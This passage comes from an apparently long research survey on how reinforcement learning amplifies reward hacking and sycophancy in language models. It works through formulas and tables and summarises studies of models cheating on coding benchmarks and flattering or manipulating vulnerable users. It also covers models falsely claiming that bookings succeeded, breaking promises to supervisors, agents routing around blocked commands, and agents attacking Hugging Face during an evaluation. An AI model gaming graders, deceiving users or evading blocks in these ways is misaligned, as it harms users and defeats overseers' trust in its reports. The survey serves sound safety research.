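Every task in the table offered the exploit except in Bottman and Oblomkov's runs, where bluffing was an exploit only if the conclusion did not follow.

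| Run | Starting rate | Exploit's lead in reward | Batch size | Steps to onset or majority | Final rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Intellect, "Tuesday" | 0.16% | not reported | 128 | no majority by step 100 | 48% |
| Prime Intellect, "midnight" | 1.56% | not reported | 128 | majority at 18 | not reported |
| Deng and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | plotted, no figure stated | 1 − honest pass rate | 256 | plotted, no figure stated | not reported |
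| Khalifa and colleagues, Qwen 7B, 1.2% exploit examples | near 0 | 1 − honest pass rate | 32 | onset within 100, majority not reported | 85% |
| Khalifa and colleagues, same model, examples removed | near 0 | 1 − honest pass rate | 32 | no onset | near 0 |
| Bottman and Oblomkov, harder problems, real checker | 6% | 8% of the bluff's reward, later reversed | not reported | majority at about 20 | 53–80% |
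| Bottman and Oblomkov, harder problems, fixed gap | 6% | 8% of the bluff's reward | not reported | not reported | at least 99.8% |

No run in the table combines a very rare exploit with a very small gap, so the table doesn't show how long training would take to amplify a one-in-10,000 exploit with a gap of half a percent. In the runs where the exploit started near zero, it was available on every task and usually earned full reward. Bottman and Oblomkov's gaps were small, but the bluff started at 6% on the harder problems, and correct use of the same answer elsewhere made it more common.

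These experiments may overstate how fast training usually amplifies exploits, because researchers chose the setups. Prime Intellect picked its words by trial and error to cover a range of starting rates, and Yudelson and Ivanov built some environments to encourage varied hacking. Researchers may also be less likely to publish a run in which no hacking emerged, which makes Khalifa and colleagues' six resistant models valuable, along with the run in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* in which the exploit never became common.

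Frequency curves also miss what a model has learned but does not show in its behaviour. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, argue that before any hacking becomes visible, training on a flawed reward teaches a model to judge whether an answer is correct and to predict whether the grader will accept it. If so, a flat curve near zero may hide learning that makes the later rise faster. Bottman and Oblomkov found that even after models had collapsed into bluffing, their internal activity still distinguished true from false conclusions, although the models no longer reported the difference.

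### How sampling changes the starting rate

The measured value of p0 depends on how the experimenter samples from the model, although all these calculations treat it as a property of the model. Khalifa and colleagues' Qwen model hacked in 96% of cases when it always gave its most likely output, compared with 85% with ordinary sampling. For a rare exploit, looking only at the most likely outputs lowers the measured rate instead, to zero if the exploit is never the most likely output.

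The sampling settings used during training have a similar effect. Deng and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely words more likely, and kept only the most probable words that together made up 95% of the probability. Suppose a model is choosing between two words, and 1% of the time it picks the one that leads to an exploit. At a temperature of 0.7 that falls to about 0.14%, and the 95% cutoff then excludes the word. Training would never reinforce the exploit along this route, but the exploit could still appear later if developers used the model with different settings.

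How often a model exploits also depends on whether it is asked to. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, GPT-OSS models still exploited about 25% of cases when not asked to look for exploits, while the rate for Qwen models fell below 5%. The Qwen models had also been slow to learn to hack in reinforcement learning. Measuring the starting rate while asking for exploits would therefore have overstated how often training could reinforce them, and by more for Qwen than for GPT-OSS.

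The largest differences come from letting a model try again. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models on a series of increasingly serious exploits, from flattery to falsifying a checklist. They thought the serious ones might be too complex for a model to discover by exploring. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) tested models without this training on the same tasks. GPT-4o mini never falsified the checklist in 10,000 separate attempts, but it did in 2% of conversations where it could see its reward, reflect on it and try again. GPT-4o falsified the checklist in 0.2% of single attempts, and repeated attempts raised the rate for some models to as high as 97%.

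GPT-4o mini had no successes in 10,000 attempts, so its success rate is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is at most 0.3%. In a related test with the same model, the researchers allowed up to ten attempts per conversation. If they did so here too, reflection made the exploit at least six or seven times as likely as repetition alone.

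*Hack-Verifiable Environments* found a similar pattern when agents played several games in a row. Agents often won and lost a few games before first using a planted exploit, and they were much more likely to use it again after that. Two of the five models never used the exploit in this set-up.

Exploits found through reflection can carry over to single attempts. McKee-Reid and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on its own highest-scoring attempts, moving from easier to more serious exploits. Two of the three training runs that generated attempts with reflection produced a model that occasionally rewrote its own reward function, even without reflecting first. None of the three runs that used single attempts did, although both methods generated the same amount of text. The numbers are small, and two of the single-attempt runs stopped early because the model found too few exploits to train on.

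The relevant p0 is therefore the exploit's rate per episode under training conditions. GPT-4o mini's starting rate on the checklist task is below 0.03% if an episode allows one attempt, but about 2% if it allows a series of attempts with feedback. With the same reward gap and step size, the higher starting rate cuts the time the exploit takes to reach a majority by at least half under replicator dynamics, and by a factor of about 60 or more under the ordinary gradient.

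## Experiments where only some episodes reward exploitation

In most of the experiments so far, every task offered the exploit, so f was 1. Real training sets are mixtures, and *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) gives a rough idea of the proportions in programming. It counted a task as hackable if an AI attacker wrote a patch that passed the task's tests but behaved differently from the reference fix. By that definition, 11 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, were hackable, as were 2 to 4 of 16 from R2E-Gym, another collection. The audit also reviewed a coding agent's training data, which consisted of attempts that had passed their tests. Two AI reviewers agreed that 6.4% of these patches were wrong, and at least one reviewer rejected 10.5%.

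Based on these figures, f appears to lie between a few percent and a quarter for such tasks. But a different attacker would find a different number, and a hackable task is divergent only if honest attempts sometimes fail.

### A chatbot whose users differ

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment with a small f. The experiment trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model, to please simulated users rather than to pass tests. In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist for people with problems such as gambling or drug use. "Gameable" users gave high ratings to replies that encouraged the habit, while the other users preferred sound advice.

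The researchers trained the model with an iterated form of KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization), which learns from separate good and bad examples. In each iteration they collected 160 conversations, used the ten highest-rated as good examples and the ten lowest-rated as bad ones, and updated the model. They repeated this until ratings stopped rising.

Williams and colleagues found that even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while still advising everyone else appropriately. They also trained with larger shares, up to the whole population, and report little sign that the effect weakened as the share fell, with no threshold below which it disappeared.

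The training method probably helped. If 2% of users are gameable, a batch of 160 conversations includes about three with gameable users. If those three get the highest ratings, they fill three of the ten places for good examples, or about 30%. Selecting extremes can therefore multiply the effective f by up to 16. An algorithm that weighted every user equally would have learned from gameable users much more slowly.

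The model recognized gameable users from notes that described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot's advice. When the researchers asked a model trained with 10% gameable users to reason privately before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user and seldom gave an openly harmful motive. If that reasoning is accurate, this was a signal-exploiting model but not a reward-seeker. But such reasoning can misrepresent what drives a model, and Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from it.

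### How well the model must recognize its chance

The model could learn the harmful behaviour without descriptions of users as gullible. In follow-up runs with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the researchers replaced these descriptions with favourite colours, red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than before. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made it more careful. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports a similar result for refusals, where conditional training taught a model to respond to an arbitrary trigger, a fixed opening sentence.

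When the researchers removed the notes and made the users' messages hard to tell apart, the model struggled to distinguish gameable users from the others after one message but could do so after two. In the hardest version, both kinds of user began with identical messages, so the model could distinguish them only from the later conversation. In that version, it gave harmful replies to 75% of gameable users and 20% of the others.

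Those mistakes matter more when gameable users are rare. Suppose a harmful reply gains δ with a gameable user and loses c with anyone else. A model that targets users this imperfectly earns more than one that never does harm if

f × 0.75 × δ > (1 − f) × 0.20 × c

If the gain δ and the loss c are equal, the share of gameable users, f, has to exceed 21%. At f = 2%, the gain would have to be 13 times the loss. If the model wrongly targeted only 1% of ordinary users, the 21% threshold would fall to 1.3%. Williams and colleagues expect the error rates to change with f, because a model that is unsure which kind of user it is talking to has to rely on the base rate.

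### Safeguards that failed

Williams and colleagues first tried diluting the training data with standard safety examples. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. One likely reason is that the safety examples did not resemble the therapy conversations, so the model could learn from both without one affecting the other.

The researchers then used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations it judged harmful before training. They tried a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point harm scale, and using the rejected conversations as bad examples. These filters often reduced harm, but none was reliably best. In the therapy setting, the conversations that passed the filters were much less harmful than the trained model's average output, yet training on these borderline cases still taught that model to behave harmfully.

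In another setting, the chatbot tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded when trained without a filter, and to talk users out of booking when trained with one, for instance by questioning their choice of destination. The filter had explicit instructions to treat hiding an error as deception, but it often failed to detect this subtler tactic.

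Sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks also failed to detect the problem. After training with 2% gameable users, the model's scores matched the original model's. Reading transcripts would reveal the misbehavior only with a large enough sample. If a model misbehaves with 2% of users, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of containing no misbehavior.

### The same settings with group-based training

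In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of these settings for GRPO. They trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and half the users were always gameable. Each run had 300 steps, with two users per step and five replies to each user. They measured how much more harmful a model's replies to gameable users were than its replies to other users.

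Larger models were less exploitative as therapists (the rank correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84) but more exploitative when giving general advice (+0.81) or discussing politics (+0.72). As therapists, the larger models earned high ratings with safe replies, so exploitation offered them little extra reward. The chatbot also had explicit notes about users' characters in the therapy setting, whereas in the other two it had to infer from writing style which users would reward exploitation. Based on ablations, Eshuijs and colleagues attribute the reversal partly to these implicit cues and partly to the chatbot's assigned role. Larger models may be better at reading the cues.

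Their measure is the largest gap at any point in training, so it may overstate lasting exploitation. It does capture late changes. For example, in a model with 4 billion parameters, exploitation did not increase during the first half of training but then rose sharply.

Eshuijs and colleagues argue that GRPO protects a safety-trained model better than KTO, because GRPO compares replies to the same user and so reinforces only what the model consistently produces. This claim may be too strong, because group normalization gives a lone high-scoring reply a large advantage. A harmful reply that appears in 1% of attempts would still occur about 15 times among the 1,500 replies to gameable users. At f = 2%, however, a run of this length would include only about 12 gameable users and 60 replies to them, so the model would have little chance to learn the exploit.

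### Wrong labels in preference data

In preference training, the equivalent of f is the share of comparisons that favour the worse response. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Let q be the probability that the model assigns to the correct response being better. A correct label pushes q up with weight 1 − q, and a wrong label pushes it down with weight q. Flipping a label therefore changes the push by (1 − q) + q = 1, whatever the model has learned so far. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) uses this constant shift to limit how far a given number of wrong labels can move a model.

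If a share ε of labels is wrong at random, the average push is

(1 − ε)(1 − q) − εq = 1 − ε − q

so training settles at q = 1 − ε. With 10% wrong labels the model favours the correct response with 90% confidence, and with 40% it does so with 60% confidence. The preference reverses only when more than half the labels are wrong.

Now suppose the wrong 10% of labels all concern one recognizable topic, with no correct labels on that topic to contradict them. A model that treats the topic separately then learns to prefer the worse response on every question about it. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* reports that a defence that assumes random errors did well against random flips but lost its advantage against targeted ones. Another defence gives more weight to easy comparisons, which can increase the harm if an attacker has flipped those.

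*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can spread false information to all users.

### How preference training amplifies sycophancy

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, is a common case in which only some episodes reward exploitation. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive how much it changes when training maximizes reward with a KL penalty. Let A be 1 if a response agrees with the mistaken belief and 0 if it corrects it, and let r be the reward. For weak optimization,

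change in the agreement rate ≈ Cov(A, r)/β

Here β is still the KL weight, although Shapira and colleagues use it for the inverse of that weight. The covariance is the average of A × r minus the average of A times the average of r, with all three averages taken over responses from the model before training. It is positive if agreeing responses tend to earn more reward.

One of the paper's test questions asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise, and the user suggests that it does. Suppose the untrained model agrees 20% of the time, and that agreement earns an average reward of 0.6 and correction 0.5. Let A be 1 when the model agrees and 0 when it corrects the user, and let r be the reward. The average of A × r is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The average reward is 0.52, so the product of the two averages is 0.2 × 0.52 = 0.104. The covariance is the difference, 0.016. It also equals 0.2 × 0.8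 × 0.1, or p0(1 − p0) times the reward gap, where p0 is the untrained model's rate of agreement. The same product sets the speed of growth in the replicator equation.

With β = 0.5, the formula predicts an increase of 3.2 percentage points, to 23.2%. The exact figure is 23.4% if every agreeing response earns 0.6 and every correction earns 0.5. With β = 0.1, the formula gives 36% and the exact calculation gives 40%, so the formula becomes less accurate as optimization gets stronger.

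Strong optimization can even reduce sycophancy where weak optimization increases it. Suppose agreement always earns 0.2, while a correction earns 1 in one case out of ten and otherwise nothing. Weak optimization favours agreement, which earns more on average. Stronger optimization, at β = 0.2, favours the rare corrections that earn 1, so sycophancy falls.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward favours agreement in practice, using questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each question and scored them with three public reward models. Agreeing responses received higher reward on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. This share was similar across reward models from 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

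These results show why an average over all prompts can mislead. Suppose the model starts with 20% agreement everywhere, and that agreement earns 0.1 more than correction on 35% of prompts and 0.1 less on the rest. The table compares a model that treats the two kinds of prompt separately with one that has to use a single agreement rate:

| KL weight β | Prompts where agreement earns more | Other prompts | All prompts | Single rate for all prompts |
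|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 20% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 0.2 | 29% | 13% | 18.8% | 17.7% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 8% | 19.6% | 15.6% |
| 0.05 | 65% | 3% | 24.8% | 12.1% |
| 0.02 | 97% | 0.2% | 34.2% | 5.3% |

The model with a single rate for all prompts becomes steadily less sycophantic, because correction earns more reward on average. The model that separates the prompts also appears slightly less sycophantic at first, but it ends up agreeing with nearly every mistaken belief on prompts where agreement earns more reward.

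Shapira and colleagues tested the predicted direction by having a model write N responses to each prompt and keeping the one with the highest reward. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. The model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning with PPO than before it. These results support the predicted direction but don't measure a rate per training step. The 30% to 40% figure is also uncertain, because the researchers instructed a model to agree or to correct, and the rewards may partly reflect differences in style.

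*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports how training on users' approval increased a different habit, saying goodbye. The researchers trained models to attract heart-shaped "Love" reactions, which often followed affectionate goodbyes. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% in a model trained moderately for these reactions (an increase of about 1.0 in log-odds) and to 2.8% in one trained more aggressively (about 1.4). Only the more aggressively trained model began to repeat its goodbyes in an obviously unnatural way.

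Raters can prefer agreement to correction in most comparisons and still produce a reward model that favours correction on average, because a few strong objections can outweigh many mild preferences. Reward models usually turn the log-odds of one response beating another into a difference in score. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other 10%, which are crude flattery, win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average log-odds are about −0.09, so it earns less reward than correction on average.

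Shapira and colleagues propose reducing the reward for agreeing with false beliefs by just enough to keep the rate of agreement at its starting level. In the muscle example, with constant rewards, the reduction would be 0.1. Developers would need a reliable detector of such agreement, and a model could learn to exploit the detector's errors.

### When clean episodes hold an exploit back

In the earlier calculations, if a model can recognize divergent episodes, f affects how quickly it learns an exploit but not whether it eventually does. Williams and colleagues' results fit this, because their model learned to target gameable users even when those users were 2% of the population. The results don't test the predicted speed, because tail selection would have changed how quickly the model learned.

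The calculations assumed that what a model learns in clean episodes stays there. Suppose instead that a fraction k of each change in log-odds carries over between clean and divergent episodes, and that the exploit loses c in clean ones. If it is equally common in both at the start, it initially grows in divergent episodes only if

f × δ > k × (1 − f) × c

In the experiment with English and Chinese reasoning, about 87% of the change carried over (k = 0.87). If gains and losses are equal, f has to exceed 47% at that value of k, 9% at k = 0.1, and 1% at k = 0.01. With gameable users at a 2% share, k would have to be below about 0.02. If tail selection raised their effective share to 30%, k would have to be below about 0.4.

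This protection can fade during training. As the model tries the exploit less often in clean episodes, training has fewer chances to discourage it. If the exploit remains more common in divergent episodes, its use can start to rise again. Clean episodes hold an exploit back best when they are similar enough to the divergent ones for lessons to carry over, and when the exploit clearly loses reward in them. If the exploit loses no reward in clean episodes, they only slow its growth. They can even encourage it, as in Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments, where correct claims on some problems made false claims more common on others.

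Penalizing only some exploits can also leave others in place. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) used six toy environments in which a monitor could detect one version of an exploit but not another. Penalizing the detectable version failed to suppress the undetectable one. The researchers had tuned the environments to produce this result, so it shows that such failures can happen but not how often.

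Some divergent episodes also contribute more to hacking than others. Deng and colleagues used their simulator to predict which prompts would contribute most, although every prompt in their main experiments was exploitable. In further training runs, acting on these predictions delayed hacking and improved task performance. Two training sets with the same f can therefore differ considerably in risk, and developers may gain more by fixing a few influential tasks than by fixing the same number chosen at random.

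## What deployed and frontier models show

In nearly all experiments so far, researchers planted the exploit or already knew about it, and most of the models were small. Companies that train frontier models combine many rewards and seldom describe them in detail. They may discover an exploit only after training has made it common.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

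OpenAI trains these models on several weighted reward signals at once. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies, and it changed how the model handled memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

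A simple example illustrates how a new signal can reverse the direction of training. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest correction 0.02 more than flattery, while user ratings give flattery 0.10 more. If ratings make up a share w of the total reward, flattery's reward gap is

0.10w − 0.02(1 − w)

The gap is −0.008 when ratings make up 10% of the reward and +0.004 when they make up 20%. It changes sign when their share is one sixth. A behaviour can therefore go from slightly lowering the reward to slightly raising it without any change in the graders.

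Even a small positive gap can increase sycophancy quickly, because models already flatter some users before this training begins. With the same gap and step size, a behaviour that starts at 20% reaches a majority about 1,500 times sooner under the ordinary gradient than one that starts at 0.01%.

OpenAI's standard evaluations before release looked good, but none of those it used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had liked it in an A/B test, which compares versions of a product on separate groups of users. These tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among other measures, so a model trained to earn better ratings had an advantage in them even if its answers had not improved.

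The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI recognized the problem about three days after the release began and finished undoing it after about five.

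This is good evidence that changing reward signals can visibly shift a production model. It is much weaker evidence about the size of the advantage, because OpenAI's account doesn't include the weights, the number of training steps or the rates of sycophancy before and after, and because several changes happened at once.

### Other shifts during production training

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarizes OpenAI's explanation of why several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and similar creatures. OpenAI had built a reward model to give its AI a "Nerdy" personality, and this reward model happened to score replies higher if they mentioned such creatures. Models trained with it mentioned them more often, and OpenAI then used some of these models' replies to fine-tune new models.

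The accidental bonus resembles Prime Intellect's reward for the word "Tuesday", but reusing old replies also means that each new model starts with a higher p0 than the last. If one round of training raises the log-odds of mentioning goblins by 1 and the next model inherits that gain, five rounds raise them by 5, enough to take the habit from 1% of replies to about 60%. A reward gap too small to matter in one run could matter over several generations of models.

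Rogero also describes how Alibaba's Qwen Team blocked some GitHub commands that coding agents could use to find existing solutions. The agents tried other commands to get around the block. Blocking one way to find solutions removes the reward for using it, but an agent that still can't solve the task gains just as much from any other way that remains.

### How often frontier models cheat on evaluation tasks

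Evaluators outside AI companies usually see only finished models. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that an early version of OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad suite of software tasks, and in 30.4% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR counted cheating in 6 of 24 runs on one RE-Bench task, 12 of 28 on another and 21 of 21 on a third.

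On RE-Bench the model could read the entire scoring function, which made cheating easier and may also have given it the idea. The tasks may have been harder too. Visible scoring code raises the exploit's success rate and harder tasks lower the honest pass rate, so both widen the reward gap. METR also used different software to run the agents in the two suites, so its figures don't show how much each difference mattered.

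The true rates of cheating are probably higher than the measured rates. METR compared two ways of detecting cheating in runs by an older Claude model. Both methods caught the same two cases, one caught two more, and the other caught one more. If the methods miss cases independently, there were about six cases in all, including one that neither caught.

Later figures cover other models, but they count different things:

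| Model | Tasks | Cheating rate | As a share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, early version | HCAST | 0.7% | all runs |
| o3, early version | RE-Bench | 30.4% | all runs |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | early version of MirrorCode, a programming benchmark | about 80% | all attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | SWE-bench Pro | 63% | successful solutions |
| Various agents | tasks that take people more than 8 hours | at least 16% | apparently successful runs |

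Rogero reports the two Claude figures, the first from METR and the second from the software company Cursor. Cursor's AI auditor judged that the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working it out. The last row is from a METR progress report (2026).

Even when cheating is uncommon, it can make up a much larger share of successes than of attempts. If an agent succeeds honestly in 10% of attempts and cheats successfully in 2%, cheating accounts for 17% of its successes. The share of successes may be more relevant to training, since successful attempts are the ones that get reinforced.

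In June 2026 cheating became frequent enough to spoil a measurement. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same agent software, though it gave no rate. METR was trying to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The result depended on how METR scored the cheating:

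| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. A training grader that failed to notice the cheating would effectively score it as in the last row, so the range suggests how generously a weak grader could reward such a model. Turning it into a reward gap would require knowing how often Sol could have solved the same tasks honestly. (OpenAI reviewed and approved METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.)

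Cheating rates also depend on the prompt. METR ran o3 twenty times with each of several instructions on one RE-Bench task. The model planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% when told not to cheat, and 95% when told to use only methods the designer would have intended. With twenty runs per instruction, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. A small replication, *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, found cheating in all ten runs with the original prompt and in three of ten with an added instruction that described the situation more fully.

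Confusion about what users wanted cannot explain all of the cheating. METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans respected the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. On other tasks, o3 consistently said that its exploit was what the user had intended. A single cheating rate may therefore include both deliberate exploitation and cases where the model misunderstood the task.

### Reasoning about the grader

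Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. Under replicator dynamics, this increase of about 2.5 in log-odds implies an average ηΔ of 0.0025 per step over 1,000 steps, or 0.00025 over 10,000. These estimates assume that recognizing an evaluation earned extra reward, but it could also have become more common as a by-product of longer or more careful reasoning.

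Models can also be aware of the grader without mentioning it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence from system cards, which are developers' reports on their tests of a new model. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

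Anthropic's findings on Claude Fable 5 are more directly relevant to the reward gap. The model's internal activity distinguished environments that were easier to exploit from harder ones, and the distinction grew during training. A model that recognizes divergent episodes can learn to exploit even rare ones. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, training reward fell. In principle, the size of that drop measures how much extra reward the model gained by tracking the grader. But suppressing a representation can also damage ordinary skills, which would make the gain look larger than it was.

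These findings concern awareness, which a model might have without acting on it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, notes that a model can reason about oversight and then ignore what the grader prefers.

### Changing what a model believes the grader rewards

Højmark and colleagues changed models' beliefs about the grader to test whether awareness affects behaviour. They fine-tuned each model on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described what the grader rewards. They chose this over the simpler method of stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a model might disbelieve the statement or recognize a test.

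Changing one belief is not enough. If a model learns that the grader prefers a certain style of code and starts to use it, it may simply have inferred that users like that style too. The researchers therefore made two copies of each model. In one, the documents stated that the grader preferred style A and users preferred style B. In the other, they reversed the preferences. The measure of reward-seeking, called the grader gap, is

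rate of A when the grader prefers A − rate of A when the grader prefers B

A model that ignores both preferences has a gap of zero, and one that follows users has a negative gap. The researchers used three harmless choices of coding style, and also tested cases where the grader's preference conflicted with that of OpenAI's leadership or with a fictional EU regulation.

They applied this to four checkpoints from an o3 training run that focused on capabilities and had no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average grader gap rose from the early to the late checkpoints, while gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations and uncertain on the other two.

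A second test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then complete its task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken, grader rewards completion | Promises broken, grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In each column, the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference. The late checkpoint broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it learned anything from the documents, so learning that the grader rewards completion changed little. Learning that the grader rewards honesty stopped most of the lying.

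The measure also gave sensible results on models whose training was known. Redwood Research had trained two models to cheat on programming tests. On one coding-style choice, the average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood independently had the impression that gpt-oss-120b became reward-seeking more readily.

The o3 result comes from a single training run, and the researchers had to adjust their documents extensively before the method worked reliably. Fine-tuning may also have changed more than the intended beliefs. Still, two copies of the late checkpoint behaved very differently when they differed only in the fine-tuning documents about the grader and the leadership. That difference is stronger evidence of reward-seeking than a cheating rate.

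Grading errors did not necessarily cause the change. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeker and a model that follows its developers' intentions can earn the same reward throughout training. Sensitivity to the grader could have grown because it helped the model work out what unfamiliar tasks required, as in the *Physics of RL* model, where a temporary skill gap is enough to produce this growth. The results are consistent with a positive Δ but are not enough to determine its source or size.

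### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents taking a computer-security benchmark attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, conclude that the agents seemed to attack mainly to understand how the benchmark's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

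Many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had been given impossible tasks by mistake. The incident therefore shows how agents behave when honest work can't succeed, which is when cheating has its largest reward advantage over honest work. The agents were also in an evaluation, where no reward was at stake.

The agents also believed that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers, and they put much of their effort into defeating this check. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never implemented it. Like the late o3 checkpoint, the agents acted on their beliefs about grading.

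Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the others. This fits poorly with simple reward-seeking, because a model that cared only about reward in its own episode would have had no reason to do it. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misbehaviour of current models as "still somewhat incoherent", though increasingly similar to the pursuit of high scores.

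The investigation did not cover training, but Rogero reports that OpenAI's models also exploited an internal software system for more than two months during training. He argues that this reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July, so no one had been measuring how often the exploit occurred during training.

### Exploits that models leave unused

Evidence from frontier models only indirectly supports Mallen and Shlegeris's expectation that models often finish training with some profitable exploits unused. For example, o3 cheated readily on RE-Bench but rarely on HCAST. Rogero finds mixed results on whether more capable models cheat more often. On one benchmark, SpecBench, more capable models cheated less.

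A low rate has several possible explanations. The model may never have sampled the exploit in training, or a KL penalty or other bias may have kept the model from using it. Developers may have trained the behaviour away afterwards. The exploit may have offered little gain if the model could already solve the tasks. Only under the first two explanations did a profitable exploit go unused throughout training.

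The published record also overrepresents exploits in some ways and underrepresents them in others. METR concentrated on o3 because it had many examples of o3 cheating, and companies have little reason to write about an exploit that never appeared. But undetected exploits are missing from the record too. A better test would be to search a finished model's training environments for exploits, as the audit of SWE-bench Verified did with an AI attacker, and then count how often the model uses the ones that increase its reward.

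### Why a cheating rate does not give a reward gap

Suppose a finished model cheats on 30% of tasks, about as often as o3 did on RE-Bench. Suppose also, generously, that this equals its rate at the end of training and that every training episode offered the exploit. The advantage that would produce this rate still depends on the starting probability, the KL penalty, the number of steps and the growth formula:

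| Assumed training | Advantage if p0 = 1 in 10,000 | Advantage if p0 = 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Long run with KL weight 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Long run with KL weight 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| 100,000 steps, no penalty, replicator | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 steps, no penalty, ordinary gradient | 0.44 | 0.005 |

The last two rows use the step sizes (0.022 and 0.23) fitted earlier to the experiment with English and Chinese reasoning. The same cheating rate is compatible with advantages that differ more than 200-fold, and developers rarely publish the figures that would narrow the range. If only 1% of episodes offered the exploit, the gap in those episodes would have to be 100 times as large in the last two rows. The entry of 0.44 would then become 44, which is impossible because a gap can't exceed 1.

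The assumption that the two rates are equal is also doubtful. METR notes that models receive no reward for their scores on its tasks, so cheating there reflects habits learned in training environments, which may have been easier or harder to exploit. Companies also usually add safety training during or after capabilities training, which can lower the cheating rate without changing the reward gap that produced it.

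Anthropic's experiment in production environments started from an artificially high p0, so realistic environments alone do not solve the problem. To estimate a gap from a production run, outsiders would need the exploit's frequency at several checkpoints, the number of steps between those checkpoints, and an audit of how many tasks were exploitable and how often honest attempts succeeded on those tasks.

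## Growth in the number and length of training episodes

A fixed reward advantage has more effect in a larger run because it acts on more updates and a rare exploit has more chances to appear. Several developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, publish the size of their runs, but companies that keep their models closed seldom do.

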